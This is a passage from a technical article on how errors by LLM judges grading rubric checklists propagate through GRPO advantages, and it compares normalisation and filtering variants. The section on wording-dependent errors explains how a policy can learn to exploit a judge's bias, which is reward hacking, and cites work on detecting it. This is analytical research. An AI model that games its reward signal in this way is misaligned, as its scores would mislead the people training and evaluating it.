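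One possible explanation is that some cases that are clear to people lie near the judge's threshold. Weng and colleagues counted a case as clear if human labels agreed under a strict and a lenient standard. Repeated judging would not reveal that a case is near the threshold, because at temperature zero a score just above it gives mostly the same verdict each time. Another possible explanation is that some rewrites cause much larger shifts than a normal error of fixed size allows. Moving an exception clause to the front of the policy was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four judges when Gemini is left out, and for DeepSeek it flipped 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. Either way, a rubric writer cannot assume that a criterion people find easy to apply is stable.

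The wording of the judge's instructions also affects where the threshold lies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that anyone who deploys a judge commits to one phrasing. A phrasing that shifts all scores equally adds no noise between the responses in a group, but it determines which criteria are borderline.

### From one check to the sum

Write α for a criterion's share of the total weight, σ² = p(1−p) for the variance of its verdict, and ρ for the correlation between two verdicts. The variance of the weighted reward is then

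$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_j \alpha_j^2 \sigma_j^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \alpha_j \alpha_k\, \rho_{jk}\, \sigma_j \sigma_k$$

The first term is the noise that the criteria contribute separately, and it shrinks as the weight is divided among more of them. The second term comes from verdicts that move together, and it is zero if the verdicts are independent.

Take ten criteria of equal weight, all exactly on the threshold. Independent verdicts give the reward a standard deviation of 0.16. If every pair correlates at 0.3, the figure is 0.30, nearly double. Adding criteria helps a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second:

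| Correlation between verdicts | 10 criteria | 100 criteria | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

These are worst cases, because most criteria in a real rubric are not on the threshold. If three of the ten are on the threshold and the other seven are settled, the standard deviation is 0.09 when the verdicts are independent and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.3.

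Unequal weights reduce the benefit of averaging. Bhattarai and colleagues express this as an effective number of criteria. If each criterion's score has independent noise with variance τ², the noise in the reward has variance τ²/M, where

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

and M stands for this effective number. The chest-pain rubric, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, has an effective number of 100/30, or 3.3. Its four criteria average out noise only as well as 3.3 equal ones would. A common correlation ρ lowers the number further, to M/(1 + (M−1)ρ), which is 2.0 for this rubric when ρ is 0.3. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, however many criteria the rubric has. Bhattarai and colleagues assume independent errors, but they had no measurements of their judge's reliability with which to test this.

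### One change of style, many verdicts

A judge checks every criterion against the same response, so a more confident tone or a tidier layout can affect all the inner scores at once. So each score's error has a part shared by all criteria and a part specific to that criterion. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a similar decomposition for judges that compare two answers. It models the judge's log-odds with a shift for each way of presenting the material, a shift for each judge, and a normally distributed residual.

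If the common part makes up a share g of the error variance, two inner scores have a correlation of g. For criteria on the threshold, the correlation between verdicts is lower, at (2/π) arcsin g. A correlation of 0.3 between these verdicts therefore means that the common part makes up about 45% of the error variance.

Suppose a confident tone raises every inner score by half of s. A criterion on the threshold then passes 69% of the time instead of 50%, and if all ten criteria are on the threshold, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.69. With a hundred such criteria, the independent noise in the average reward falls from 0.16 to 0.05, but the confident tone still raises the average by 0.19.

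How strongly errors correlate in practice is uncertain. In human grading, the "halo effect" is the tendency of a general impression to influence separate marks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in language models that scored several traits of student essays. The average residual correlation between traits was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two other sets of essays, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of two human raters. The judges gave graded marks for broad traits, which probably overlap more than checklist items do.

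Yazdani and colleagues found much weaker correlations between yes/no verdicts, averaging 0.04 to 0.12 across their datasets. At those values, ten criteria on the threshold would give a standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.23. But errors cause only part of the variation in verdicts, so the errors could correlate more strongly than the verdicts do. The researchers also showed that a single estimated quality per response explains 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria. That quality is estimated from the judge's own verdicts, so a general bias towards confident answers would look the same as real merit. The remaining dependence was concentrated in criteria with similar wording.

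Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, provide evidence that the correlations matter. They derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric prefers the worse of two responses. This limit falls as the ratio of the weighted sum's squared signal to its noise variance rises. Criteria that repeat what others measure add signal but also correlated noise, so the ratio soon stops improving. On 10,200 human preferences, weights that correct for correlation raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 73.7%, from 71.2% with equal weights. Adding criteria can also lower accuracy. On a smaller set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one that a model had written from the prompt alone. Irrelevant or misdirected criteria may explain that drop better than correlation does.

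A judge can check criteria one at a time or read the whole rubric and return all the verdicts together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work that recommends separate checks to avoid halo effects. Separate calls prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the same response, in the same style, each time.

### When one failed check costs everything

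All-or-nothing scoring makes the reward itself a yes/no cut. If ten independent criteria are each two s above the threshold, each passes with probability 0.977, and its verdict differs between two rewordings only 4% of the time. All ten pass together with probability 0.977¹⁰, or about 0.79, so the all-or-nothing reward differs 33% of the time, and each difference is a full point. The reward's standard deviation is 0.40, compared with 0.05 for the average of the ten verdicts. Correlated errors make this reward steadier, although they make a sum noisier. If the ten verdicts always moved together, the reward would differ between rewordings only 4% of the time.

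This is consistent with the better results of all-or-nothing training in *AdvancedIF*. *AdvancedIF* suggests the fraction of criteria met may carry more of the judge's noise, which can be true when most responses are poor. A response that clearly fails one criterion scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring whatever the other verdicts are, while the fraction still changes with each of them. All-or-nothing scoring is noisiest for responses that nearly meet every criterion, and these become more common as the policy improves.

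Some methods apply a yes/no cut to only part of a rubric. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge gives graded scores, but a score below 0.5 on any essential criterion sets the whole content reward to zero. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 on one such criterion can therefore remove the entire content reward. If calling emergency services were essential in the chest-pain rubric, a judge that wrongly marked it as unmet would reduce a perfect reward to 0 instead of 0.6.

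*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and rewards a group only if all of them pass, so that a policy cannot earn reward for the easy criteria while failing the important one. This makes the reward more sensitive to a single verdict. In a group of three equally weighted criteria where the other two each pass 90% of the time, independently, a flip in the third moves the reward by the whole group's weight in 81% of cases. In an ordinary sum, it would move the reward by a third of that weight.

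A compound criterion gives credit only if a response meets every part. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the example "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters", which a response fails if it lists the alphabet but omits the number. If the alphabet is clearly there but the statement about the number is borderline, flipping the verdict on the number changes the reward by the points for both parts. Splitting the criterion into two equally weighted ones halves that change and cuts the resulting variance to a quarter. *Rubricon* accepts grouping where one part is little use without the other, as with the latitude and longitude of a place.

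Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much compound criteria affect scores in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They split each compound criterion into separate items that shared its points, then had the same judge grade the same responses again. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered them by 8 to 16 points, because a response could previously earn full credit with a single item. The estimated share of compound criteria ranged from 11% to 30%, depending on which model classified them.

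These changes come mainly from the new rule for partial credit, and the experiment did not count how many verdicts flipped. In the threshold model, one borderline part can flip the verdict on an "all of" criterion, but an "at least one of" criterion stays at yes as long as one part is clearly met. Splitting an "at least one of" criterion into its parts could therefore make the reward noisier.

### Judges that reason before answering

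The formulas for flips and variance require only the probability of a yes and the correlations between verdicts. Relating that probability to the distance from the threshold also requires assuming that rewording causes small, normally distributed shifts. Yazdani and colleagues found that the exact curve matters little, because their model ranked verdicts almost equally well with a normal curve and a logistic one. But they had switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so this result applies to judges that answer directly.

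*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when judges write out their reasoning first, their score distributions are often sharper, so the final answer often shows little doubt. Some models routinely give near-binary scores. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), the median probability of the losing verdict was about one in ten billion in an audit of extreme cases, and some judges' scores were too polarised for threshold tuning.

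A near-certain verdict can still be sensitive to wording. A judge might first reason about whether "seated and still" counts as rest, then assign nearly all the probability to yes or to no. A different phrasing could lead the reasoning to the opposite conclusion and an equally confident verdict. If one phrasing in twenty did this, two phrasings would give different verdicts 9.5% of the time, more than twice the rate for a response two s above the threshold. The probabilities of the final words would not reveal this sensitivity.

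## What GRPO does with one changed verdict

The wrong verdict on response B's advice about rest lowered its reward by 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so the effect of this change on training depends less on its size than on how much the other responses' rewards differ.

### Eight equally good responses

Suppose eight responses to the chest-pain question all meet the three heavier criteria and none suggests noting when the pain began. Each should score 0.9. The judge wrongly marks the last criterion as met for one of them, so that response scores 1.0. The group's mean is then 0.9125 and its standard deviation 0.033. The response with the wrong verdict has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven have −0.38 each.

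The missing criterion could instead have been the advice to call emergency services, which has four times the weight. Seven responses would then earn 0.6 and one would earn 1.0, and the advantages would again be +2.65 and −0.38. For a flip that adds δ to one reward in a group of G equal responses,

$$A_{\text{flipped}} = \frac{\delta\,(1-1/G)}{\delta\,\sqrt{G-1}\,/\,G} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{others}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

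The weight δ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If a criterion is wrongly marked as unmet, the signs reverse, so the response with the changed verdict gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. In a group of 16, the size used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the magnitudes would be 3.87 for the response with the changed verdict and 0.26 for each of the others, with opposite signs.

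Some implementations divide by the sample standard deviation, which changes the figures for eight responses to 2.47 and 0.35. Many also add a small constant, such as 0.0001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a criterion with 1% of the total weight would produce an advantage of 2.57 instead of 2.65, so its small weight would still have almost no effect on the advantage.

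*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation in a model that recommends films. If a film's reward is the share of people who suggested it, a film named by one of 40 people can receive the same advantage as a film named by all 40. The paper also shows that a plain 0-or-1 reward limits the problem. With eight responses that are not all tied, the standard deviation of such a reward is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can change the scale by a factor of at most 1.51. A weighted checklist has no such limit, because its rewards can differ by as little as the weight of the lightest criterion.

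In one of Li and colleagues' runs with the fractional reward, the policy drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. With a different model and a control on answer length, the same reward trained as well as the 0-or-1 version. They therefore treat the cancellation as a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

### When the responses really differ

Now suppose the judge scores all eight responses correctly, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.23, and the response with 0.7 has an advantage of +0.22. That response meets every criterion except naming the symptoms of a heart attack. The table shows its advantage after the judge wrongly marks one of the three criteria it meets as unmet, and compares this with the same error in a group whose correct rewards are all equal.

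| Criterion wrongly refused | Weight | Advantage in a group of equals | Advantage in the varied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | +0.22 |
| Noting when the pain began | 1 | −2.65 | −0.16 |
| Rest while waiting | 2 | −2.65 | −0.54 |
| Calling emergency services | 4 | −2.65 | −1.18 |

In the varied group, an item's weight does affect how much a flip changes the advantage, and each flip does less damage. Even a flip on the lightest item changes the response's advantage from slightly positive to slightly negative. The flip on the item about rest also moves the response below one that deserved a lower score and level with another. The other seven responses' advantages rise by only 0.08 to 0.13.

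An error is most likely to change the sign of a response's advantage when the response is near the group's average. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes independent, normally distributed errors and notes that the sign can change when the error is about as large as the response's true distance from the mean. In a large group, a response whose true quality is one standard deviation above the mean would get the correct sign about 98% of the time if the errors were half as large as the spread in quality, 84% if they were equally large, and 69% if they were twice as large.

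The effect of a wrong verdict also depends on how a response got ahead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies a method that leaves out random criteria during training. Before the division by the standard deviation, the noise this adds is largest for a response whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion and smallest for one that is slightly better on many. A wrong verdict removes a lead much as leaving out a criterion does.

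The share of noise in the advantages can be written down. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) splits each reward into the true quality f and an error with variance τ². The group's variance is then about Var(f) + τ², and the errors supply the fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

of the variance in the advantages. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors 0.05, the fraction is 20%. If the policy then becomes more consistent and the spread in quality falls to 0.025, the fraction is 80%. The advantages are just as large as before, because the division rescales every group that is not tied to the same total. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower limit on the error in a prompt's gradient, which grows as the inverse of the group's reward variance.

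This weakens the benefit that Bhattarai and colleagues calculated for long rubrics, whose independent errors average out. With a hundred equal criteria instead of one, the noise in the reward has a tenth of the standard deviation. But if the responses are equally good, the group's spread is also a tenth as large, and dividing by it restores the noise to full size. Longer rubrics reduce noise in the advantages only when the responses differ in quality.

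Experiments with AI agents suggest that the problem can be severe. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents attempted long tasks on which they rarely succeeded. A very small extra reward supplied most of the reward differences within some groups, most extremely when every attempt in a group failed. Dividing by the standard deviation was enough on its own to make the difference between catastrophic and harmless runs. The small reward came from predictions rather than a judge, but a rubric criterion with a small weight can dominate a group in the same way.

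### Most criteria have no effect on the update

Criteria that receive the same verdict on every response cancel out of the advantages. *RuACT* (2026) calls these criteria inactive and reports how common they were when training Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with eight responses per question and Qwen3-32B as judge. Of 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion on one question, 60.9% were inactive. All eight responses failed the criterion in 25.2% of observations and met it in 35.7%. The inactive share hardly changed during training and is within the 52% to 81% range that Yazdani and colleagues found.

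Giving an inactive criterion more weight does not change the advantages, because it adds the same amount to every response's reward and GRPO subtracts the group mean. The rubrics for these questions have 7.5 criteria on average, so about three are left to determine the advantages. When the verdict on one of those three flips, only about two other criteria also affect the advantages.

A flip can also make an inactive criterion active. Suppose all eight responses meet a criterion, and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one. At least one verdict will be wrong 15% of the time, and the criterion will then appear to distinguish between the responses. If this applied to every inactive criterion, and 60.9% of criteria were observed to be inactive, about 72% would really be inactive. Roughly a quarter of the criteria that appeared to distinguish between responses would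 do so only because of a wrong verdict.

That estimate is probably too high for criteria that every response clearly meets or fails, since the threshold model predicts few flips far from the threshold, and it would be too low for borderline criteria. If the judge instead misreads a criterion and fails all eight responses on it, the advantages don't change, but the policy learns nothing from that criterion.

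*RuACT* also tries to make inactive criteria useful. If no response meets a criterion, a frozen copy of the policy receives the criterion in its prompt and guides the policy's training. This can work because the model can often meet the criterion when prompted with it. In a test on 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%. If every response meets a criterion, another model proposes narrower "child" criteria, and *RuACT* keeps those on which the current responses differ.

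Selecting criteria because the verdicts differ carries a risk, since flips also make verdicts differ. The researchers compared the resulting rewards with an independent judge's assessment of quality:

| Criteria used for the reward | Pairs of responses with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
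| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled criteria separated the most pairs but ranked them correctly only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Differences between rewards are therefore a poor measure of how useful a rubric is for training. The matched criteria improved agreement by only three points, but the full method raised Qwen3-4B's average on four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.5% to 59.1%.

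### Removing the division

The simplest change to GRPO is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which also removes a correction for the length of each response. The change was meant to address a problem on mathematics questions with a correct answer, not noisy judges. Dividing gives extra influence to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves, because their rewards have a low standard deviation.

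With this change, the effect of a flipped verdict on the advantage again depends on the criterion's weight. In the first group of eight, the wrongly credited response now gets an advantage of 0.0875 if the criterion has weight 1 and 0.35 if it has weight 4. The wrong verdict still affects the update, but less when the criterion has a lower weight.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how dividing by the group's standard deviation affects the update when the reward is a single yes/no verdict. With the division, as in GRPO, the update is the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of credited and uncredited responses. Without it, that difference is multiplied by the standard deviation squared. A group of eight with one dissenting verdict then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO.

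The best evidence that removing the division helps with noisy rewards comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, whose experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model that gives finely graded scores. The change raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference in mathematics, with exact 0-or-1 rewards. This contrast fits the explanation that the division amplifies noise, but the experiment did not measure the reward model's noise, and a checklist may behave differently.

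Leaving out the division can also remove a useful signal. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Instruct to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, either 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. On a later test, the model trained with ordinary GRPO produced the correct format in 76% of cases. Without the division, the figure was 0%, averaged over five runs. The first reward probably overwhelmed the second because its range was much larger. GRPO amplifies small differences whether or not they are real, and here the differences in format were real because a program checked them reliably.

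### Filtering tied groups

Tied groups, which provide no training signal, are common even when the verdicts are correct, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards. *DAPO* (2025) drops tied groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. It argues that these groups shrink the overall gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. In its experiments on competition mathematics, adding this step raised accuracy from 42% to 50%.

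The filter keeps any group whose rewards are not all tied, even if the only difference comes from a wrong verdict. Suppose that 50 of 100 groups would be tied under a perfect judge, and wrong verdicts break 10 of those ties. Of the 60 groups that survive the filter, a sixth differ only because of a wrong verdict. Refilling the batch with more usable groups makes the update less noisy, but a sixth of those groups will still differ only because of a wrong verdict.

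The proportion may be worse on hard prompts. If 1% of responses deserve an all-or-nothing reward and the judge wrongly grants it to another 1%, half of the apparent successes are false, and the filter keeps the groups that contain them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on such prompts filtering strengthens the penalty for unsuccessful responses much more than the reward for successful ones. In a group of eight kept because of one false success, this pushes the policy away from the other seven responses, which may be just as good.

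*RuACT* applied this kind of filtering to rubric rewards, which raised the average on two medical benchmarks from 45.6% to 47.8%, close to the 48.2% from its own method. Discarding uninformative groups can evidently be worthwhile despite the judge's errors. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, with eight responses per prompt, the filter hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75 and used substantially more compute.

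### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO keeps the division but applies it to each reward before adding the results. This addresses a problem with GRPO, which gives the same advantages to different situations. With two responses and two yes/no rewards, GRPO turns total scores of 0 and 1 into advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages for scores of 0 and 2, although the better response is now ahead on both rewards. GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second. It then divides again across the whole batch to keep the advantages in a stable range.

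Across five runs on tool calling, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. On difficult competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for both accuracy and brevity solved 29.4% of problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. These rewards came from programs and reference answers, so the gains do not show that GDPO works well when a judge makes mistakes.

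In a rubric, GDPO would treat each criterion as a separate reward. It applies the weights after dividing by the standard deviation, so the weights would no longer cancel in a group whose responses are otherwise equal. But dividing each criterion separately also emphasises isolated verdicts. If one response of eight fails a criterion, it gets −2.65 before weighting, while a criterion that splits the group evenly gives +1 and −1. That is a ratio of 2.65 in magnitude, compared with 1.75 if only the mean were subtracted. A flip on an inactive criterion usually affects one response, so GDPO would emphasise the kind of isolated verdict that errors tend to produce.

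Liu and colleagues also found that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. When they lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, GRPO's rate of overlong answers to competition problems shifted by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. Cancellation would contribute to this whenever responses differed only in length, but it cannot be the full explanation because the same changes also had little effect under GDPO. The researchers attribute the result to the length reward being much easier to earn.

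### Splitting a score into levels

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) designed the method in *ODRPO* for unstable judges. They first tested how unstable a judge was by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts and Qwen3-30B-A3B score each response 16 times from 1 to 10. The text was identical every time, so the test measured random variation, not sensitivity to wording.

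They compared the 16 rankings of each group using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and 0 if there is no agreement. The median W was 0.614, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two scorings. For some responses, the 16 scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a level of 0.9.

Instability is therefore not limited to yes/no verdicts, although this scale included a yes/no rule. The prompt required the lowest score for any response that violated one of five requirements, such as factual accuracy, so a different verdict on one requirement could turn a 10 into a 1. W is also lower because the judge ran at a temperature of 1 and because eight responses from one model are often close in quality, which leaves their order to chance.

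ODRPO, short for Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization, replaces each score with a series of yes/no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10? For a score r and level k,

$$r^{(k)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r \ge k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad A = \sum_{k} w^{(k)}\,\frac{r^{(k)}-\mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}$$

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation at that level. A level that every response passes or fails contributes nothing. The weights w can all be 1. In the "Gini" version they are largest where about half the responses pass, and they also rise with the level. The "Gini-Median" version further reduces the weight of levels below the group's median score.

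Suppose eight responses deserve scores of 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, but the judge mistakenly gives one of the 7s a score of 1. Under GRPO, this outlier inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in advantage between the responses scored 6 and 8 by two thirds, from 2.83 to 0.95. Under ODRPO with equal weights, the gap shrinks by only 5%, because the error mostly affects levels 2 to 6, which all the other responses pass.

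The table gives the size of the outlier's negative advantage relative to the gap between the responses scored 6 and 8.

| Method | Outlier's advantage divided by the gap |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.6 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | 3.5 |
| ODRPO, Gini weights | 1.7 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median weights | 1.0 |

Splitting the score protects the comparison between the other responses, but only the weights reduce the penalty on the misjudged response. With equal weights, its relative penalty is even larger than under GRPO. Gini-Median does best here because the mistaken score is far below the median. It would give less protection against a mistaken score of 10.

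The experiments trained two models on the same general prompts, with one score per response. Three benchmarks measured factual accuracy, preference over the untrained model, and instruction following. The averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.469 | 0.442 |
| ODRPO, Gini | 0.475 | 0.448 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median | 0.481 | 0.449 |

The gains over GRPO are between 0.006 and 0.012. The paper's headline improvement of 14.8% is a relative gain on one benchmark, from 0.142 to 0.163, over a different baseline, MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. Such small differences are hard to distinguish from chance. The preference benchmark has 805 prompts, so sampling alone gives one win rate a standard error of about 0.017, and the largest gain over GRPO there with either weighting was 0.013. The paper also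 doesn't report how much its averages vary between training runs. Reward dropped suddenly partway through the ordinary GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model, which may explain some of its lower result.

Two further comparisons raise doubts about whether noise reduction explains the gains. In the example, the weights limit the outlier, yet ODRPO with equal weights averaged 0.478 on the 7-billion-parameter model, above the Gini version and only 0.003 below Gini-Median. Patel and colleagues also had the judge score each response up to 32 times and used the most common score as the reward. With MaxRL, repeated scoring achieved a win rate of at most 0.546, while ODRPO reached 0.569 to 0.572 with a single score per response. If random variation in the scores were the main obstacle, repeated scoring should have recovered more of the difference.

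The method has a theoretical advantage that does not depend on noise. When a reward has three or more levels, GRPO's average update need not be the gradient of any single objective, so training may not steadily increase any one quantity. Splitting the score into levels restores such an objective, but the experiments also used the Gini-Median weights and the final division across the batch, which break this property again.

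ODRPO has also not been tested on weighted yes/no checklists, since its judge gave one overall score. The paper's more general formula multiplies each level's advantage by the distance between neighbouring rewards. In the group of eight otherwise equal responses, a flip on a criterion with a tenth of the weight would then give an advantage of 0.265 before the batch-wide division, and a flip on one with four tenths of the weight would give 1.06. The advantage would therefore depend on the criterion's weight, as it does without GRPO's division. With a single yes/no criterion there is only one level, so the advantages within the group are the same as GRPO's.

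## Why wording-dependent errors can be learned and random ones cannot

A policy learns to exploit its judge only when many updates push it in the same direction. Errors that depend on wording do this, because they keep pushing the policy towards wording that the judge passes more often. It is reasonable to worry about random errors too, since GRPO can give a large advantage to a single wrong verdict, but they push in different directions from one update to the next.

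### The gradient argument

For a response y, the judge's score can be written as

$$s(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here q(y) is the true quality and b(y) is the part of the error determined by the text. The last term, ε, changes each time the judge reads the same text and averages to zero. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) start from the same three parts in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a yes/no criterion, q is 0 or 1, and q + b is the share of repeated judgments that return yes.

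If the advantage is the score minus the group mean, the expected update for a prompt is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-\bar{s})\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] \;\propto\; \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[q(y)] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[b(y)]$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The random error drops out because it averages zero for every text. The update raises expected quality and expected bias together, with nothing to tell them apart. A judge that is equally lenient towards every response does no harm here, because a constant b has no gradient.

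The chest-pain rubric's criterion on rest is worth 0.2 of the reward. Suppose the policy writes "sit down and rest" half the time and "seated and still" the other half. A biased judge credits "sit down and rest" in 90% of judgings and "seated and still" in 60%, while a noisy judge credits both in 75%. With either judge, two responses picked at random get different verdicts 37.5% of the time. But the biased judge gives "sit down and rest" 0.06 more reward on average, so the expected update makes that wording more common. The noisy judge gives both wordings the same average reward.

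Flips that look like noise across rewordings may therefore be a preference that the policy can learn. Judging identical texts twice reveals only a slight difference between the two judges, with verdicts changing 33% of the time for the biased judge and 37.5% for the noisy one. Their effects on training differ much more, because over 100 small updates a constant push adds up to 100 times its size in one update, while independent random pushes add up to only about 10 times theirs.

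The derivation leaves out GRPO's clipping and its division by the standard deviation. The division does not change the conclusion about wording, because two equally good responses still have the same expected advantage if errors depend only on true quality. Experiments with purely random rewards show that an effect from clipping is harder to rule out.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Random flips of a yes/no verdict do not quite average zero, because a criterion that is met can only lose its point and one that is not met can only gain it. Let ρ₊ be the false positive rate, the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits, and ρ₋ the false negative rate, the share of met criteria that it refuses. If v* is the correct verdict and v the judge's, then

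$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid v^*] = \rho_+ + J\,v^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

Subtracting the group mean removes ρ₊, which leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured error rates as shares of all criteria, so converting them to J requires an assumption about how many criteria the responses met. If they met half, J on medical prompts was about 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.26 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. J also changes the effective weights in a checklist. If the judge's J is 0.5 for the advice to call emergency services and 1 for the other criteria, that criterion's weight of 4 has the effect of a weight of 2.

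Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect under GRPO for a reward that is a single yes or no. The gap in expected advantage between correct and incorrect responses is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If p is the probability of an incorrect response and η sets the speed of learning, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

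Incorrect responses die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy has no direction to move in. While J stays positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

The slowdown varies during training as the share of correct responses changes. With false positive and false negative rates of 20%, J is 0.6. The gap is then 60% of what a perfect judge would give when half the responses are correct, but only 41% when 90% are correct. At 90%, a perfect judge's rewards vary little, so dividing by their standard deviation widens the gap more than it does for a noisy judge, whose rewards still vary a lot.

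In code-generation experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, Rad and colleagues found the predicted turning point at J = 0. But results also depend on the type of error. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3 the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. Dividing by σ may explain part of this. When most responses are wrong, frequent false positives raise σ more than frequent false negatives do, which shrinks the gap further.

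### Training runs with random flips

Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on mathematics while reversing the rewards on a random share of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85% without reversals. At 50%, where J is 0, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

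Reversing every verdict for a question is also a mild form of noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that it reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability x, the expected advantages are the correct ones multiplied by 1 − 2x, so they are smaller but in the right proportions, and a tied group stays tied.

Their experiments used simple Python problems with three tests each and rewarded the share of tests passed, which resembles a checklist with three equally weighted criteria. They reversed test results with 10% probability in four patterns and recorded the best score on correct tests.

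| What each reversal affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

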